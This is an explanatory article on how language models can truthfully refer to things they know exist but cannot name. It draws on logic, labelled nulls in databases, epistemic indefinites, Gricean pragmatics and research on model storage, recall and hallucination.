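# How language models can refer to things they cannot identify without inventing details

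## What does it mean to know that something exists without knowing which thing it is?

Large language models often have good grounds for treating something as real but lack the name, number or date that would identify it. Suppose a user asks which statute requires companies in New Zealand to report data breaches. The model's training text included news stories about breaches, advice from law firms and descriptions of the duty, which is enough to indicate that a statute exists, but the model cannot recall its title or the section. The correct answer is Part 6 of the Privacy Act 2020, where section 114 covers telling the Privacy Commissioner and section 115 covers telling the people affected (New Zealand Legislation, 2026). A model without those details may well cite "section 42 of the Data Security Act 2016", although New Zealand has no act by that name.

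For this model the statute is a known-unknown entity, which means the model has reason to believe the statute exists but does not know which statute it is. Bertrand Russell described the human version of this state in the 1912 chapter *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, calling it "merely descriptive knowledge". His example is the man with the iron mask, a prisoner of Louis XIV. We know that he existed and a good deal about him, but not who he was. For Russell, a person in this position knows that exactly one thing fits the description "the so-and-so", but does not know any truth of the form "*a* is the so-and-so" where *a* is something the person is acquainted with.

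W. V. Quine drew a related line in 1956 between believing that there are spies and believing of some particular person that he or she is a spy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* writes the two beliefs like this, where ∃x means "there is some x such that":

- Ralph believes: ∃x (x is a spy)
- ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)

Only the second would give the FBI a reason to talk to Ralph. The model's belief about New Zealand law has the first form, "there is some x such that x is a statute requiring breach reports", but the model cannot identify which statute x is.

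Words like "know" and "believe" are shorthand when applied to a model. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable test of whether a model has access to a piece of knowledge. The model passes if some rewording of the question, or some change of instruction or sampling settings, gets it to answer correctly without adding hints.

Because of how a language model produces text, a missing detail rarely shows up as a gap. Unless someone has connected it to a search tool, the model cannot look up a statute. It builds its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selecting one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. After the words "under section", a number is almost certain to come next. The model can therefore give nearly all the probability to numbers but divide it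 among dozens of them, so that no single number is likely. It still selects one, and the result is a fabrication, meaning a specific detail that the model supplies without knowledge to support it. To the reader, it looks the same as a number the model had learned well.

### Four situations that are easy to confuse

A model may know that something exists without knowing which thing it is, but its knowledge can have other kinds of gaps too. A question may give a name or only a description, and the name may belong to something famous, something obscure or nothing.

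| Situation | Example of a question | A truthful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Named and familiar | Who is the footballer Robert Lewandowski? | The facts the model has, stated plainly |
| Named but unfamiliar | Who is a certain lower-league Polish athlete, given by name? | The model has no reliable information about this person, who may well exist |
| Described but not identified | Which statute requires New Zealand companies to report data breaches? | There is one, and the model cannot give its title or section |
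| Named but nonexistent | What is the Hong Kong bookshop Storyhouse like? | The model knows of no such shop, and there may not be one |

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models from the Bielik family about famous people and places, real but obscure ones, and invented ones with plausible Polish names. The models wrote about all three groups in almost the same way. Of 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, two were refusals, one was hedged, and the rest were direct assertions.

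The models also made mistakes about famous athletes. Under lenient marking, the smallest model answered correctly for about 6 of 42 famous athletes and the largest for about 33. The small models mostly got the person right but then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. Even a familiar name can therefore come with known-unknowns, because the athlete surely has a record of titles that the model lacks.

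Obscure names and invented ones are even harder to tell apart, because a model's training data contains little or nothing about either. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested models on more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and entities made by recombining pieces of real ones, such as a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented things had a correlation of 0.755 with the rate for rare real things, but only 0.322 with the rate for common things. This is a reason for the cautious wording in the last row of the table. Jung and Gonen treated a concept as nonexistent only after searching a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, and they concede that some of their inventions may exist, so a model working from memory has no grounds to be more certain.

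The wording of a question also affects how often models treat invented things as real. Six widely used models made this mistake in 16.2% of cases when asked whether the thing existed, but in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Asking what it meant falsely presupposes that it exists, and the models often accepted that assumption.

When a model knows facts about a thing but not its name, as with the New Zealand statute, its position is close to the reverse of having an unfamiliar name and no facts to attach to it. A bare "I don't know" is a fair reply to a question about an unfamiliar name, but in reply to a question about the statute it leaves out something true and possibly useful. Quiz questions usually describe a thing and ask for its name in the same way. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for invented content, includes a question about who relieved General Douglas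 MacArthur in April 1951. The description fits only one person, and only the name is missing.

A model can sometimes recognize the meaning of a name that it fails to produce. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) gave three small models descriptions of 200 everyday things. For some items, a model could not produce the word but could pick the right description for it from four options. Cárdenas Piepereit compares this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, but only as an analogy. In other cases, the model may never have learned the name, and the two failures look the same from the outside.

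### Where the belief in existence comes from

A model can learn that something exists from text that mentions it directly. For example, New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner tells organisations that under the Privacy Act 2020 they must report a breach that has caused or is likely to cause serious harm, and that it expects the report within 72 hours. A model trained only on passages like this one would learn the duty, the threshold, the deadline and the title of the act, but not the number of the section that imposes the duty.

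The other way to know that something exists is to infer it from general facts about the world. Books have authors and court cases have docket numbers, so a model can infer that a particular book has an author and a particular case has a docket number, even if it has never seen the name or the number. The philosopher David Kaplan's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is the shortest spy. If there are finitely many spies and no two are the same height, one of them is the shortest, and anyone can work this out without suspecting anyone of being a spy.

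How we know that something exists affects how much else we can say about it. Russell ranked cases by their distance from acquaintance, and put the man with the iron mask one step nearer to us than "the most long-lived of men". We know things about the prisoner that do not follow from his having worn a mask, whereas all we know about the longest-lived man is what the description contains. A statute that a model has read about is like the prisoner, because the model can also report the threshold and the deadline. If the model has merely inferred that a docket number exists, as we do with the longest-lived man, it would be fabricating if it said anything more than that there is one.

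Inference can also go wrong. *Beowulf* had an author, or several, but no record of a name survives, so the truthful answer is that nobody knows who wrote it, not just that the model doesn't know. Some rules also rest on custom rather than statute, such as the British monarch's assent to bills that Parliament has passed. A model that assumes every rule has a statute would wrongly infer that an act requires this assent.

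The breach question fails in another way if the user asks about the United States, because "the statute" in Russell's sense requires exactly one statute, and the country has no single one. Carol Hayes, in *Comparative Analysis of Data Breach Laws*, describes the federal laws on the subject as narrow or specific to one sector, and notes that all 50 states had their own breach laws by 2018. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) surveys the requirements in those states and the District of Columbia one jurisdiction at a time. The helpful reply corrects the question and asks which state the user means. Belief that something exists therefore needs its own degree of confidence, which should be very high for the docket number of a published case and much lower for a single national statute.

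### Hallucination and abstention

Broadly, a hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model produces, but researchers disagree on the details. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from openly expressed uncertainty, and 4 had done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for confident wrong answers, so "I'm not sure, but maybe section 42" would not count.

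Bang and colleagues use a different standard, the model's training data and input text. By their definition, a model whose training ended in September 2023 does not hallucinate if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, although the 2024 Paris games made that answer false. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to accommodate such differences by treating hallucination as a visible error in the model's internal picture of the world and asking every evaluator to specify which world the model should match.

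Fabrication does not match any of these definitions, because it depends on whether the model has support for a detail, not on whether the detail is true. If a model picks "section 114" at random from fifty candidates, it has fabricated the number even if the number is correct. A model that repeats a wrong section number it learned from a careless website has said something false, but it did not fabricate the number.

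A model that abstains, meaning it declines to give any substantive answer, can still make false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models had declined to answer questions about invented concepts, and found that 11 of them contained false claims about something related.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Granularity is how specific an answer is. "Section 114 of the Privacy Act 2020", "the Privacy Act 2020" and "a New Zealand statute" answer the same question at three levels. Each answer implies the more general ones after it, so a more general answer can never be less probable. A model might reasonably be 30% confident in the section, 85% confident in the act and 99% confident that some statute exists.

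Confidence here means how likely an answer is to be right, expressed as a number. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) distinguish a model's internal confidence, which shows in whether it would give the same answer if asked again, from the confidence its words convey. The two often differ. A model may sound certain every time it answers, even if it would name a different act on each attempt.

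A confidence score can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often answers with that confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 60%. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but they can't help decide which answers to withhold because they are all the same.

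Suppose another score gives 90% to 50 of those answers and 30% to the other 50, and that 45 of the first group and 15 of the second are right. This score is just as well calibrated. Withholding the low group removes 35 of the 40 errors but also loses 15 right answers. The AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The flat score gets 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, and the second score gets about 0.81.

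That is near the top of what real systems achieve. Yona and colleagues report that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and found that abstaining often enough to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% also discarded 52% of its correct answers.

### Three demands on an answer

A user who asks about breach law wants a reply that is true, useful, and not misleading about how much the model knows. Any one of these goals is easy to meet without the others. For example, a model can avoid saying anything false by always declining to answer, or look helpful by always giving a section number.

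Bang and colleagues tested models from 2024 on questions with answers in Wikipedia and found that developers' models differed widely in how often they declined to answer. Out of every 100 questions, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B declined 83, got 9 right and got 8 wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 4, got 53 right and got 43 wrong. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do to the person asking.

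The demand not to mislead is separate from the demand for truth. The lucky guess of "section 114" is true and useful, but it misleads the user about how far to trust the next citation. A flat "I don't know" can mislead in the other direction by suggesting that the model cannot tell whether New Zealand has such a law at all. Yona and colleagues compare a good model to a good doctor, whose patients trust them to distinguish diagnoses from hypotheses, not to know everything. They argue that this honesty is easier to achieve than freedom from error because a model's words need only match its internal confidence, not the outside world. However, a model that is confident of the wrong act will pass their test and still send the user to the wrong law.

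The model can answer the New Zealand question truthfully, without overstating what it knows, by saying that a statute exists but that it cannot give the citation. That answer is enough for someone deciding whether to report a breach, but someone drafting a court filing still has to find the section.

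## What can be said truthfully about a thing one cannot identify?

A reply such as "a statute requires this, but I can't give its title" may look like a damaged version of a proper answer. In logic it is a complete statement with its own conditions for being true. Let S(x) mean "x is a New Zealand statute", N(x) mean "x requires companies to report data breaches", and p stand for the Privacy Act 2020. Two different claims are then available:

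- ∃x (S(x) ∧ N(x))
- S(p) ∧ N(p)

The claim "New Zealand's Privacy Act 2020 requires notice" implies "some New Zealand statute requires notice", but not the other way round. A speaker who asserts only the general claim therefore runs less risk of being wrong. It is false only if no New Zealand statute requires notice, whereas the claim about the Privacy Act would also be false if the duty were in some other act. The same claim about the invented "Data Security Act 2016" cannot be true.

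An existential statement can still carry a lot of information. If S(x) means "x is a statute", N(x) means "x requires notice", and T(x) means "x sets a threshold of serious harm", then ∃x (S(x) ∧ N(x) ∧ T(x)) means that some statute both requires notice and sets that threshold. Splitting it into "some statute requires notice" and "some statute sets a threshold" loses that link, because the two could be different statutes.

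### Labelled blanks in databases

Database designers faced the same difficulty with incomplete records. In the relational model, which stores data as tables, a symbol called a null marks a value that exists but is currently unknown. Imieliński and Lipski (1984), in *Incomplete Information in Relational Databases*, pointed out that ordinary nulls cannot show whether two missing values are the same. They instead used labelled nulls, which are variables such as x and y. Every x in a table stands for the same unknown value. In their example, a timetable lists the same unknown teacher, x, for the databases course on both Monday and Thursday.

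The same device works for authors. Many scholars think that one unidentified poet wrote both *Pearl* and *Sir Gawain and the Green Knight*, which survive in a single medieval manuscript. A table that accepts their view looks like this:

| Poem | Author | Manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| *Pearl* | x | Cotton Nero A.x |
| *Sir Gawain and the Green Knight* | x | Cotton Nero A.x |

Some questions about this table have "certain answers", which the lecture slides *Incomplete and inconsistent data* (2018) define as answers that do not depend on how one interprets the missing information. We can find them by asking the question for each real name that could replace x and keeping only the answers that come up every time.

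| Question | Certain answer |
|---|---|
| Which manuscript contains *Pearl*? | Cotton Nero A.x |
| Did one person write both poems? | Yes |
| Which other poem has the same author as *Pearl*? | *Sir Gawain and the Green Knight* |
| Who wrote *Pearl*? | None |
| Did Chaucer write *Pearl*? | None, because it depends on who x is |

With two ordinary nulls in the author column, the second and third questions would have no certain answer either.

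Imieliński and Lipski proved that, for a large class of questions, a computer can treat x as if it were an ordinary name and still get correct results, without trying every possible name. This shortcut fails for questions that involve "not". If asked which poems are by someone other than Chaucer, the computer would return both poems because "x" and "Chaucer" are different symbols, although x might be Chaucer. A person makes the same mistake if they assume that an author they cannot name is someone they have never heard of.

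A table of labelled nulls cannot properly record some results. Suppose someone asks for *Pearl* if x is Chaucer and for *Sir Gawain* if x is anyone else. Exactly one poem meets the request, and it is certainly in Cotton Nero A.x. Entering either title in the table would assert more than is known, and entering a null would lose the fact that the poem is one of those two. Imieliński and Lipski therefore added a column that states the condition under which each row holds. In ordinary English, one can write "either *Pearl* or *Sir Gawain*".

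Most everyday databases are less strict. Guagliardo and Libkin note that SQL, the standard query language, disregards whether answers are certain for the sake of speed, and can return answers that are "just plain wrong". Suppose a shop has two orders and one payment, and the payment's order number is missing. A common query for unpaid orders looks for orders with no matching payment. SQL cannot match the missing number to either order, so it lists both as unpaid, although the payment must have settled one of them. The error comes from treating a payment with a missing detail as if the payment itself were missing.

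### Words that mark ignorance

Some languages have a word for "one of these, but I can't say which". Linguists call such words epistemic indefinites. A Spanish speaker can say that María married *un estudiante*, "a student", and add "namely Pedro". *Modal indefinites* (Alonso-Ovalle and Menéndez-Benito, 2010) notes that the addition sounds odd after *algún estudiante*, because *algún* signals that the speaker doesn't know which student it was. A close English equivalent is "some student or other".

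A speaker who uses *algún* may still know a good deal. In one of their examples, Pedro is playing hide-and-seek and is sure that Juan is in the house, but not in the kitchen or the bathroom. Pedro can properly say that Juan must be in *alguna habitación*, "some room". The word doesn't require every room to be possible, but it does require at least two, so it would no longer fit if Pedro had ruled out every room except the bathroom.

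Alonso-Ovalle and Menéndez-Benito explain this as an inference by the listener. The word *algún* does not let the speaker narrow the possibilities to one. The listener wonders why the speaker did not make a stronger claim, such as "in the bedroom", and concludes that the speaker had no grounds to. As evidence, they note that a speaker can cancel the inference by adding "in fact, I know exactly who", and that it disappears when "it is not true that" comes before the sentence.

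Mathieu and Zamarlik (2024) argue instead that ignorance is part of the word's conventional meaning. The intuitions are delicate, because in a later paper, *Epistemic Indefinites* (2013), Alonso-Ovalle and Menéndez-Benito themselves mark "and I know who" as odd after *algún*. On either account, a speaker who secretly knows the student's name says nothing false about the marriage but misleads listeners about what the speaker knows.

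It is not always clear what counts as knowing which one. The 2013 paper discusses an example from the linguist Maria Aloni, in which two cards lie face down. You know that the ace of hearts wins, but not whether it is on the left or the right. So you know which card wins if you are asked for its suit, but not if you have to point to it. Likewise, a model may be able to identify New Zealand's breach statute well enough to explain the duty, but not to cite it.

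### Saying less than the question asked

People can also convey ignorance without any special word. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagines two people planning a holiday in France. One wants to visit a friend, C, and asks where C lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." Both know that this is not enough to plan a visit, so the reply conveys that the speaker doesn't know exactly where C lives.

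Grice explains the reply with two norms of conversation, which he calls maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires, and they should not say things they lack adequate evidence for. The speaker can't name a town without breaking the second maxim, so they give the region. The listener assumes the speaker is cooperating and infers that the speaker doesn't know the town.

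That inference can be wrong, because the speaker may know the town and want to keep the two friends apart. The reply would still be true. A speaker may also refuse openly, by saying "my lips are sealed", which gives the listener no reason to infer ignorance. The abstract of *Plural Epistemic Indefinites* allows for unwillingness in its account of *algún*, describing the speaker as "unable (or unwilling)" to identify the person.

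The inference also depends on what the listener needs. If the listener only wanted to know whether C has warm summers, "the South of France" would be a full answer, and the speaker might well know C's street address. In another of Grice's examples, a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy job by praising only the student's English and attendance. The reader knows that the teacher could say more, so infers that the teacher has a low opinion of the student's philosophy rather than no knowledge of it.

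These problems are worse with a language model because the user knows little about why it answers as it does. A model might reply "a New Zealand statute" because it doesn't know the title, because its instructions call for short answers, or because its developer trained it to avoid legal citations. If it adds "I can't give its title", the user doesn't have to guess which reason applies. Grice's second maxim also helps explain why fabrications are so convincing. Listeners normally assume that speakers have evidence for what they say, so an exact section number suggests that the speaker has seen it.

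### How precisely people choose to answer

Psychologists have studied how both speakers and listeners choose between a precise answer and a safe one. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked people to rank estimates by preference. In one question, about the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, participants saw the estimates "140–150" and "50–300" and learned that the correct answer was 159. Ninety percent preferred the first estimate, although only the second contained the answer.

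Yaniv and Foster suggest that people judge an error relative to the estimate's precision. They measure this as (t − m)/g, where t is the true answer, m is the midpoint of the estimate and g is its width. When the true answer is 159, "140–150" scores (159 − 145)/10, or 1.4, and "50–300" scores (159 − 175)/250, or about −0.06. The wide estimate is much more accurate by this measure, so its unpopularity shows that people will give up some accuracy for a more informative answer.

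People who give estimates seem to make the same trade. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), Yaniv and Foster put 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of 43 or 44 people. One group picked a scale for each answer, such as a decade or a century, as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. Their ranges contained the truth 55% of the time. Another group had to give ranges they were 95% sure of, and those contained the truth only 43% of the time. The median person in that group would have needed ranges 17 times wider to reach 95%.

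The people choosing scales gave coarser answers when they knew less, but not nearly coarse enough to be reliably right. Had they used the finest scale for every question, they would have been right about 5% of the time. On the scales they chose, their success rates ranged from 37% to 56%, except on the coarsest scale, which always included the answer.

Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, looked more closely at how people choose between precise and broad answers. They gave 40 students 40 questions with numerical answers, such as the year the Berlin Wall fell. The students answered each question twice, once with a narrow range or exact figure and once with a range about five times wider on average. They then chose which of the two answers they would give as an expert witness before a government committee.

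| Answers | Share correct |
|---|---|
| All narrow answers | 32% |
| All wide answers | 75% |
| The answers students chose to give | 59% |

The students gave the narrow answer 41% of the time and showed some skill in choosing when to give it. It was right in 50% of those cases, but would have been right in only 21% of the cases where they gave the wide answer.

In a second experiment, 32 students also estimated the chance that each answer was right. Their confidence in the narrow answer was the best predictor of whether they gave it. This fits a rule of giving the narrow answer if it seems likely enough to be right, and the broader one otherwise. Given one right and one wrong answer, the students would be more confident in the right one about 75% of the time, which is within the range Yona and colleagues report for language models.

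A post co-written by Matthew Mandelkern argues that people who give overly narrow estimates aren't necessarily overconfident, because they are also trying to be informative. The second experiment suggests that people are both overconfident and trying to be informative. The experimenters fixed the width of each answer, so a wish to be informative can't explain the students' stated confidence. On average, the students gave their narrow answers a 45% chance of being right, but only 28% were.

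People are worst at judging how precise to be when they know very little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that respondents with little knowledge often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, even when they could make them as broad as they liked, because an answer broad enough to be safe would have been too vague to be useful. When respondents were allowed to answer "don't know", they could avoid choosing between an overly precise answer and a uselessly vague one.

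### Seven forms of answer

A model that has learned that New Zealand has a breach-reporting statute, but can't identify which one it is, can reply in at least seven ways. The most helpful reply depends on what the user plans to do with it, but each makes a different claim and can be false in a different way.

| Form | Example | What it asserts | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I don't know." | The speaker lacks the answer | The speaker has the answer |
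| Statement of existence | "A New Zealand statute requires this, but I can't give its title." | At least one statute imposes the duty, and the speaker lacks its title | No statute imposes the duty, or the speaker can give the title |
| Description by known properties | "It's the statute that makes companies tell the Privacy Commissioner about breaches likely to cause serious harm." | Exactly one statute fits the description | No statute fits, or more than one does |
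| Coarser answer | "It's a privacy act that Parliament passed between 2015 and 2025." | The statute belongs to this broader group | The statute is about something else, or its date falls outside the range |
| Short list of candidates | "It's either the Privacy Act 1993 or the Privacy Act 2020." | One of the listed acts is the right one | Neither act is the right one |
| Hedged guess | "It's probably section 114 of the Privacy Act 2020." | The speaker's evidence makes this answer more likely than not | The evidence is weaker than that, even if the guess turns out to be right |
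| Placeholder | "Companies must report serious breaches under [title and section to be found]." | The duty exists, and a title and section belong in the blank | The duty does not exist, or no statute imposes it |

"I can't help with that" asserts even less than "I don't know", since a speaker who knows the answer could also say it. A description tells the user more, but each added property could be wrong. If the model misremembered the statute's threshold as "any harm", its description would fit no statute, although the claim that the statute exists would still be true.

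A list of candidates can be true and still contain a fabrication. "Either the Privacy Act 2020 or the Data Security Act 2016" is true if one of the two is right, but it also suggests that both acts exist. Longer lists are more likely to include the right answer, but they narrow the search less.

One wrong answer does not show that a hedged guess was false. If the duty had turned out to be in section 115, "probably section 114" might still have been a fair report of the evidence. Checking whether such guesses are well calibrated requires many of them.

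A placeholder implies that the missing detail exists, even though it makes no guess about what the detail is. A blank for "the US federal statute requiring all companies to report breaches", for example, would send someone looking for a law that does not exist. In a longer document, the blanks also need labels. If "[Statute A]" appears in two paragraphs, the reader knows that both refer to the same act, and whoever finds the title can fill in both places.

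## Why can a model know of something and fail to name it?

A model that cannot give a statute's title may never have learned it, or may have learned it but fail to produce it for this question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* calls a wrong answer a confabulation if the model fills a gap where it has no relevant memory, and a semantic illusion if the model can answer an equivalent form of the question correctly.

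A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A name that rarely appears in the training text may affect them too little for the model to retain it, especially if the model is small. For example, news reports and law firms' advice might describe New Zealand's breach rules hundreds of times but cite the section only once or twice.

### Telling stored facts from recalled ones

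In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two failures in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model had stored this fact, they gave the model the start of the article, up to the words "along with bassist", and let it continue. In a second task, they followed the same passage with a direct question. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right in more than half of eight attempts on either task.

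A model counted as knowing the fact only if it passed four questions without seeing the passage. Two asked for the bassist in different words, and two named the bassist and asked for the band. The models answered with and without "thinking", which means writing intermediate text before the answer.

| Model | Not stored | Stored and recalled at once | Stored and recalled only with thinking | Stored but not recalled |
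|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 2% | 72% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 62% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 66% | 10% | 20% |
| Gemma3-27B | 23% | 36% | 9% | 32% |
| Gemma3-1B | 85% | 1% | under 1% | 13% |

The table leaves out the few facts, under 1% for each of these models, that a model got right with thinking after failing the storage tests. In the Gemma family, the larger model stored far more facts than the smaller one, but it also had more stored facts that it couldn't recall.

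Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main obstacle for the strongest models. Their definitions make that conclusion somewhat more likely. A model can pass the storage test on either of two tasks, with about 100 words of helpful context, but it must pass all four questions to count as knowing the fact. Developers are also likely to include Wikipedia in training, whereas a docket number or the section of a minor act is more likely to be missing altogether.

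Rarity affects recall as well as storage. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-read pages and 84.6% of those from the most-read pages.

Models can also choose the wrong name from a pair even when they know the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to pick the right scientist from two candidates, and separately tested whether they knew the fact that ruled out one and the fact that fitted the other. For one Claude setting, the model got both facts right when tested separately in about 61% of the cases where it chose the wrong scientist.

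### Questions asked in reverse

Legal writers usually name an act before describing what it requires. A user who describes the duty and asks for the act reverses that order, which is often harder for a model. Berglund and colleagues named this problem the "reversal curse" in 2023, after finding that models trained on "A is B" often could not infer "B is A". Other researchers have since traced it to left-to-right prediction, the way training proceeds, or a lack of text that states facts in the opposite order.

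Calderon and colleagues found the same weakness in 12 of their 13 models. With thinking turned off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when the question reversed it. But the reversed questions were no harder when the models could choose from four options, and nine models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models had learned the link in both directions and failed only to recall it.

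That may not hold for every fact. Many of these facts probably appear in both orders somewhere in the training text, so we can infer little from the result about facts that appear there in only one order. Recognizing a name among four is also easier than producing it.

### How much thinking recovers

Thinking reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 percentage points to 2. It helped models trained to think before answering recover 40–65% of the stored facts they had not recalled at once, but less than 20% of the facts that had failed the storage tests. The smaller Gemma models, which had no such training and were only told to reason step by step, became less consistent.

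Recalling a bassist's name requires no reasoning, so it is not obvious why thinking should help. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Thinking to Recall* by replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash's thoughts with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of factual questions was 26.2% with the repeated phrase, compared with 20.6% without thinking. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so some of the benefit comes from the extra computation.

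The content of the thoughts helps too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had recalled while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. It first answered "Jitari Malla" when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but correctly named Birendra when given a list of the earlier kings.

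Sometimes the model invents these intermediate facts. On the same set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every checked fact in the thinking was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions account for some of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when comparing answers to the same question.

### Right answers that never come out

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found cases in which a model seemed to have stored an answer but failed to produce it even after repeated attempts. They put about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They paired every right answer with every wrong one and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

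They scored the answers both externally and internally. The external scores came from the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of producing the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether it was correct. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier they had trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations.

For example, Gemma-2-9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Two right answers and four wrong ones formed eight pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. The model's probability of producing each answer ranked the right one higher in three pairs, and the probe did so in all eight. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, although the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

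On average, the probe's knowledge score was 40% higher than the best external score (14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma). For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when the model also had to give the right answer a probability below 1%.

This is evidence of recognition, because the researchers had to supply the missing answer before the probe could rank it. The probe can also rank the right answer first because it recognizes the others as wrong. When the probe could choose only from the 1,000 answers the model had generated, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among them.

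### The comparison with a word on the tip of the tongue

People often fail in a similar way. In a 1966 experiment, Brown and McNeill read out definitions and asked participants for the words. Some participants felt sure they knew a word but couldn't produce it, and they could often report part of it, such as the first letter. In later experiments, hearing the first sound of the word often helped people recall it.

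In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave a comparable cue to 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. On three sets of English quiz questions, they started each reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model finish it. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, and 40–50% in 13 of the models. These figures count only answers of at least two tokens, so the cue was never the whole answer.

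A random token made every model less accurate. In the Llama-3.1 models, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, and a generic opening phrase made no difference. The right token is still a hint, since anyone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris.

To test for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions that had the same type of answer, such as two places. They gave the model each question once with the first token of its correct answer and once with the first token of its partner's answer. They matched the pairs so that the model had considered both starts about equally likely, and used only questions where the right start was not among the model's likely candidates. Four models continued the right start more confidently in 60–67% of cases, against 50% by chance. This suggests that the models recognized some of the right starts, but the preference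 is small enough that many of the corrected errors may have been good guesses.

Other evidence suggests that many of these were recall failures. When Llama-3.1 8B reasoned through each question 16 times without a cue, it found the answer at least once for 77% of the errors the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. The model was much worse at finding the right start by itself. Searching through 36 possible first characters gained little, because the model usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the right one.

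Cárdenas Piepereit looked for the missing names inside the three small models. Out of 200 everyday things, Qwen2-0.5B had matched 65 to their descriptions without being able to name them, SmolLM2-1.7B 33 and Phi-3-mini 39. The study compared each model's internal state after processing a description with its state after processing the name, and ranked the right name against ten others of similar familiarity and length. The right name scored 1 if it ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, and so on. At the best layer, the three models averaged 0.76, 0.90 and 0.91 across all 200 items, compared with 0.27 by chance.

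Cárdenas Piepereit also copied the internal states from a description into a prompt without one, which made the right name more likely. Copying in random numbers or the states from descriptions of other things had less effect, but the difference was much smaller when the other description was of a similar object. However, copying the states for every word of a description is close to supplying the description itself. Copying only the final state had almost no effect halfway through the network, and another method of reading out the name performed near chance.

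Similarity scores for things a model couldn't name were not significantly lower than for matched things it could name, but copying the states raised the name's probability less. The name information was therefore weaker but not absent. This result is tentative because each model had only 15 to 34 matched pairs.

Like people, models can fail to produce a name but recognize it when someone else supplies it, and they can often complete it when given the beginning. This similarity does not establish a shared mechanism. Neither study measured a feeling of knowing, which is central to the human state, or tested whether a model that fails to produce a name can still report its first letter or number of syllables. The hints can also differ, since a token can be a whole word, which gives away much more than a single sound.

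### Can a model tell which failure it has?

If a model has stored a name but can't recall it, more thinking or a cue may help the model recall it. If the name is absent, the model needs to give a less specific answer or search for the name. People make a similar choice based on the feeling of knowing. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants searched their memories longer for items they were more likely to recall.

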